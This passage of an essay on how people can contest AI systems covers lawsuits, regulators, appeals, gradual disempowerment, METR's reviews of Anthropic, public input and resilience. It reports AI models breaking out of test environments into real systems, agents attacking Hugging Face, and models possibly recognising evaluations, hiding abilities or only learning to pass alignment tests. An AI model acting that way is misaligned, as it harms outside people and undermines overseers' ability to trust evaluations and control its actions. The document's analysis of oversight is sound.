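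The owners can also afford to litigate for years. Idaho's patients found it expensive to sue a small state's Medicaid agency, and OpenAI has far more to spend on its defence than the agency did. That may be one reason state attorneys general, who can demand documents and don't need a paying client, have become so prominent in these disputes. A poor owner isn't necessarily better for claimants, though, because Character.AI's bankruptcy means that anyone with an unsettled claim has to compete with its other creditors.

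The products also change much faster than courts can rule on them. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and retired it from ChatGPT 21 months later. Garcia's suit against Character.AI lasted about two years from filing to dismissal and never reached trial. If a court finds that GPT-4o was defective, the model will already be gone from ChatGPT, and OpenAI can argue that its newer models behave differently. The claimants could still win damages, but an order to protect current users would need new evidence about the current model.

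Frequent updates also help people who contest these systems, since a company that changes its product every few weeks can easily add a safeguard. But frequent updates make the safeguard's effect harder to check than the changes that followed *Gender Shades*, which the researchers could check by repeating their test. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot has become safer for teenagers has to test long conversations, on a model that the company may replace before the results are ready.

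## Which channels could work on far more capable AI

Nobody has yet contested an AI system that runs most of a benefits agency or a hospital. Any view about which channels would work on one must therefore be inferred from earlier cases, and is less certain than the cases themselves. Most of the wins in those cases depended on some or all of five conditions: people noticed the harm, they could name an owner, an institution could compel that owner to act, a fallback existed, and the owner could undo the harm or pay for it. Each condition becomes somewhat harder to meet when AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves, do much of an organisation's work.

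### How well the old conditions hold

People may never learn what an AI agent did to them, whereas England's students noticed their grades at once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times its Claude models got into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, until August, when it found it while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It then searched 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged.

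AI agents leave much fuller records than caseworkers do, so harm may become easier to find for people who can search those records and harder for everyone else.

AI agents still have owners, but several organisations can share responsibility for one mistake. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model acted beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Those affected could blame the institute for the open connection or Anthropic for the model.

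Anthropic has wavered over a similar question, according to the campaigner Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms of the company appear in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Calvin says Anthropic told Congress that Claude's hacking was best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, and later retreated from this. The difference would matter to a claimant, because a misconfiguration suggests that whoever set up the test is at fault, while misaligned goals suggest that whoever trained the model is. The law could largely solve this problem by making both liable and letting them divide the damages afterwards.

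Making sure that somebody can give the owner orders is harder. In November 2026 the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about passages it had removed from a METR report on AI's role in its research. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied that it couldn't give the committee the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. Institutions outside the United States may have little power over the companies whose models affect their people. An order to stop also works only if the owner knows what its agents are doing, and California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim.

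Fallbacks look the most fragile. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is quickly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that organisations are adopting it faster than they can guard against the risks. Suppose a benefits agency has 200 caseworkers who each decide 50 claims a month, or 10,000 in total. The agency gives the work to AI agents and keeps 20 caseworkers for difficult claims. If a court orders it to switch the agents off, the remaining staff can decide only 1,000 claims a month, and another 9,000 people join the queue every month. A judge who sees that queue may let an unlawful system keep running.

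Compensation will often still be possible, since an agency can refund a wrongly calculated debt no matter what kind of system calculated it. But an AI agent that repeats one mistake a million times could leave its owner owing more than the owner can pay. Compulsory insurance would help in such cases, as it does with cars.

### Courts, regulators and appeals

Courts may handle complicated AI better than expected, because a judge can sometimes rule against a model's owner without understanding the model. The SyRI judges never saw the risk model, and they held that secrecy against the state. A system that nobody can explain should be easier to stop where the law requires its owner to justify it.

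People will also sue the largest AI companies in large numbers if the law gives them a clear right. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) counts 142 American lawsuits over the use of copyrighted works to train AI, and he represents the plaintiffs in eight of them. But someone harmed by an agent's decision usually can't point to anything as definite as an author's book in the training data. The US government has also filed a statement in one of the copyright cases supporting the view that training on copyrighted works is fair use.

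Time is the bigger problem, because companies replace their models quickly. It would help if unions and associations could sue before deployment to make an organisation prove that it had a fallback and a working appeals process. Dutch and Italian law already let groups sue without identifying a victim, although SyRI and Deliveroo's ranking were both in use before anyone sued. Companies would object, with some justification, that competitors and habitual opponents could use such suits to delay useful products. A fixed deadline of a few weeks and a short list of questions for the judge would limit such delays.

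Regulators don't have to wait for a victim to come forward either. If a regulator could order a search like Anthropic's and choose the questions itself, it could find people who don't know that a system has harmed them. None of the earlier channels could find such people among Uber's drivers or the people in SyRI's files.

Politics could prevent regulators from getting or using this power. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI but isn't publishing it, so outsiders can't see what the government checks. Companies also try to influence who may regulate them. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress, and it leaked. Mowshowitz thought the bill wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin objected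 that some of its wording seemed meant to stop states from blocking dangerous AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the bill better, but pointed out that it had supported SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, when regulation was politically unpopular. State attorneys general have been among the most active in challenging AI companies, so a federal law that kept them from acting would remove one of the better channels.

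Regulators would also notice more faults if they pooled complaints. Suppose 20 million Americans use an assistant that gives dangerous financial advice to one user in 100,000. That is 200 people, of whom perhaps 20 complain. If those complaints are split among 50 state offices, most offices receive none and the others see what looks like bad luck. A shared database would show 20 people describing the same fault, and a rule could require a regulator to investigate once a set number of matching complaints arrived.

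Individual appeals could become almost free once models both write and decide them. An agency could also review every refusal without waiting for an appeal, which would help the many people who never file one. But the reviewer may repeat the original mistakes. Suppose a system makes 1,000 wrong decisions. A reviewer that misses a random 10% of errors leaves 100 of them in place. If the reviewer is a copy of the system that made the decisions, whatever caused the first copy's errors will probably cause the same errors in the second. The agency may then miss nearly all 1,000 errors, even though it could truthfully say that it had reviewed every case.

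To catch such shared errors, people would have to decide a random sample of cases from scratch, including cases nobody appealed. This would cost money, but it would also keep some staff in practice in case the agency has to switch the system off.

### When institutions no longer need people

Political pressure could grow as more people come to depend on the same few models. One bad update can give millions of people the same complaint on the same day, as happened on a smaller scale when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. But agents' mistakes may also reach people one household at a time, as Robodebt's letters did, and a government that relies on a system has a strong incentive to defend it. Public notice before deployment would help people organise while the government can still easily change its plans.

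*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives a deeper reason to expect this pressure to weaken. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work. Workers can strike, taxpayers can resist, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. If AI does this work more cheaply, organisations that keep using people fall behind those that don't. A state that taxes AI companies instead of wages then has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. The paper compares such a state to countries that live on oil revenue and can ignore their people.

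These changes also reinforce one another. For instance, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on influencing the law, and the new law can make human labour even less necessary. This can happen without any AI rebelling, and each step can look sensible to the people who take it.

This argument applies most to workers' collective action, which depends on an owner needing their labour. A strike by couriers achieves little against a company that can deliver without them. The engineers who build AI have more power for now, as Google's staff showed when they ended its work on Project Maven, but they are also automating their own jobs. Calvin lists Claude as leading 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. White reports that METR found Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR also estimates, with uncertainty, that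 AI's own work explains most of the speed-up.

Workers could use their current leverage to win rights that would outlast it. A union might accept automation in return for a say over how the AI agents make decisions and a guarantee that the employer keeps enough trained staff to take over from the agents. Such an agreement would be much harder to get once the employer no longer feared a strike.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that even artificial general intelligence won't bring a truly "post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, people inside organisations will keep some power to object. But this only partly answers Kulveit and colleagues, because workers could lose much of their leverage well before AI replaced every official.

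A better reply is that Arkansas's home-care patients and England's students each won something in earlier cases, though neither group could threaten to strike. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these groups won in societies that still depended on most adults, and had help from lawyers, journalists and voters whose own work mattered. No past case can settle this, because no country has yet been able to do without its workers.

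Norway, however, was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its people's taxes. Kulveit and colleagues are probably right that people's economic leverage will shrink as AI takes over more work. How much else people lose depends on whether courts and elections still work by then.

### What METR's reviewers could and couldn't establish

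Better AI also helps outside auditors, an advantage the other channels lack. Auditors also have more access than before. *Gender Shades* tested products that anyone could buy, while METR now sees some of what a company keeps secret. METR's recent work on Anthropic is a good test of how far such access goes.

On 20 October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had reassured them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that such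 methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers describe their review as fairly lightweight. They read only Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication or remove passages, though it did neither.

Even so, the reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion. METR (2026) had already done this in May, when it found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The October reviewers could also compare what Anthropic knew with what it had published. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which readers of that version had no way to discover.

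The reviewers had only the report, so they couldn't check whether it was accurate or left out something important. They also couldn't say how long the risk would stay low. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, each improvement makes the last review less relevant. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

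More capable models may also be harder to test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. A model that detects a test can behave better there than elsewhere. The face classifiers in *Gender Shades* couldn't detect tests, so the researchers could trust that customers would get similar results.

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the team has six members and the company can't veto their conclusions. It can still remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk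 freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR was at least allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers can't check which fits best. The public had seen too little in November, as the reviewers had in October, and White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

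Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but an accountant would face stricter rules. The point about authority is more serious, because any of the four companies covered in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could have withdrawn at any time.

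A law could fix much of this by giving auditors a right of access and funding them through a levy on developers, with a public body choosing who audits whom. But a law couldn't tell auditors how to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that nobody has a settled way to do this. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra wants the evidence made public so that researchers can develop standards from it. If a funded auditor were bound by confidentiality, everyone else would have to rely on its judgement.

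### Who decides which risks count

METR's staff can examine things that a home-care patient or a driver never could, but they don't speak for either. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argue that AI safety isn't a purely technical problem. They say no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which risks count, which harms matter and whose values a "safe" model follows. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues made the related complaint that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate decisions in an engineering elite.

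This criticism applies fairly well to METR's reviews. Anthropic chose the claims about its models, and METR assessed whether the evidence supported them. If an insurer used Claude to deny requests for nursing care, the patients would have no part in METR's review, and they would learn nothing about how their own requests were handled from a finding that catastrophic risk was low.

The obvious reply to Lazar and Nelson is that affected people can't see the most dangerous failures. Patients know when their care hours fall, but they can't tell whether a model is hiding an ability from its developer. A global catastrophe would also affect everyone, so no smaller group would have a special claim to speak.

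That reply justifies using experts to estimate the risk, but doesn't show that they should decide how much risk is acceptable. Calling a risk "low" tends to mix the estimate with that decision. Suppose METR and Anthropic agreed that a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. Whether to accept that chance in return for better medicines and higher profits is a political question, and someone who gains neither may well answer it differently from someone who owns shares.

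Developers have tested ways to involve the public. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth (the first author of *How AI Fails Us*) and others describe one test they worked on. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed 1,127 statements on an online platform called Polis and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a "constitution", a set of principles for training a model. They trained one model on it and another on principles that Anthropic's staff had written.

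The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on it showed less bias across nine social categories and performed about as well as the other model in language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The public can evidently write usable rules that don't make a model worse, at least for the small models in this experiment.

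Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, comparing the views of about 1,000 people from different countries with its written rules for its models. The participants mostly agreed with the rules, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't. In both cases the company, not the participants, chose the questions and decided which answers to use.

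These schemes were consultation, because nobody was required to respond to demands. A panel of citizens chosen by lot would come closer to contestation if it could read the redacted evidence in confidence, question both METR and the company, and require a public reply before a model's release. Members wouldn't need to know how to test a model, just as jurors don't need to know how to run a DNA test. But the panel would work only if the company had to wait for it before releasing the model, and no developer seems to have agreed to that.

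### Harm that nobody can undo

Most contestation starts after something has gone wrong. That is a serious objection to relying on it for dangerous AI, since courts cannot compensate people killed in a pandemic. Even the software in the earlier cases did permanent harm, including the deaths that families linked to Robodebt. AI can also do harm faster than people can contest it. England's government dropped its exam model exceptionally fast, but still took longer than OpenAI's agents needed to attack Hugging Face.

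People can sometimes contest a system before it does any harm, as the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers and campaigners in some cities did with facial recognition. Because they were objecting to a plan, they won without having to prove an injury. A legislature could likewise prohibit a particular use of AI in advance, such as letting agents control a power grid without a human operator, or declare a moratorium until developers met certain conditions.

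Developers can choose to slow down. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety after a series of incidents. White says Amodei has proposed legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, to keep humans involved. Such legislation matters more than a voluntary pause because a company can end a pause it chose for itself.

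Advance bans are harder to apply to general-purpose models than to facial recognition. A city has to recognise what it is banning, but these models do many things, and some of their abilities surprise the people who train them. The danger can also begin before deployment. The incidents at Hugging Face and in the British government's test happened during evaluations, so a ban on selling or using the models wouldn't have prevented them. A ban on training would have to cover private data centres in several countries, where residents and city councils can't see what the computers are doing.

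A ban on something catastrophic also has to work nearly every time. A facial recognition ban still protects most people if one police department evades it, but one violation of a moratorium on a sufficiently dangerous model could defeat the moratorium's purpose. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten developers each have a 2% chance per year of secretly breaking a moratorium, independently of one another. The chance that all ten comply for five years is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so a violation is more likely than not. Not every violation would end in disaster, but a campaign that wins a ban still needs someone to enforce it.

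Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that society should rely less on stopping dangerous models. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how fast people and organisations can change will limit its effects more than its capability will. Two of them had compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they treat alignment as one of several defences. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these.

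They are also wary of people who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make AI fit around them. They say delay can provide useful time, but defending the status quo for its own sake blocks progress, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. This is a fair warning about contestation, since a union that sues before deployment may be protecting the public or only its members' jobs.

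But many people in the earlier cases wanted institutions to change too. Home-care patients asked for decisions someone could explain, and drivers for fares they could check. The kind of institutional reform Kapoor and colleagues favour would have to include faster courts, and regulators who can read agents' records. Otherwise, people would have little say over the changes it was meant to manage.

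In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue that each new technology brings a period in which people find harmful uses faster than laws and customs can control them. They think society can no longer consistently absorb such shocks. If they are right, AI's harms could spread before institutions react.

Much depends on how quickly AI learns to do open-ended work. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on messier ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents wrote. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't contradict them, because it concerned well-specified tasks. But it doesn't show that the gap will last either, and a plan for resilience shouldn't assume that it will.

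Resilience helps most when harm begins small. If a hospital can still treat patients after switching off a faulty agent, it may prevent a mistake from becoming a disaster, and a court will find it easier to order the switch-off. Regulators could require a fallback for any AI system that people depend on for care, income or electricity, and make the system's owner practise using the fallback. If the hospital had to work without its agents for one day every few months, its managers would learn which tasks the staff could no longer do. The drill would also show a judge how long patients would have to wait if the agents stopped. No fallback would bring back people killed by an engineered virus, so the most dangerous systems would still need limits before anyone built them, and inspectors who could tell whether developers were complying.
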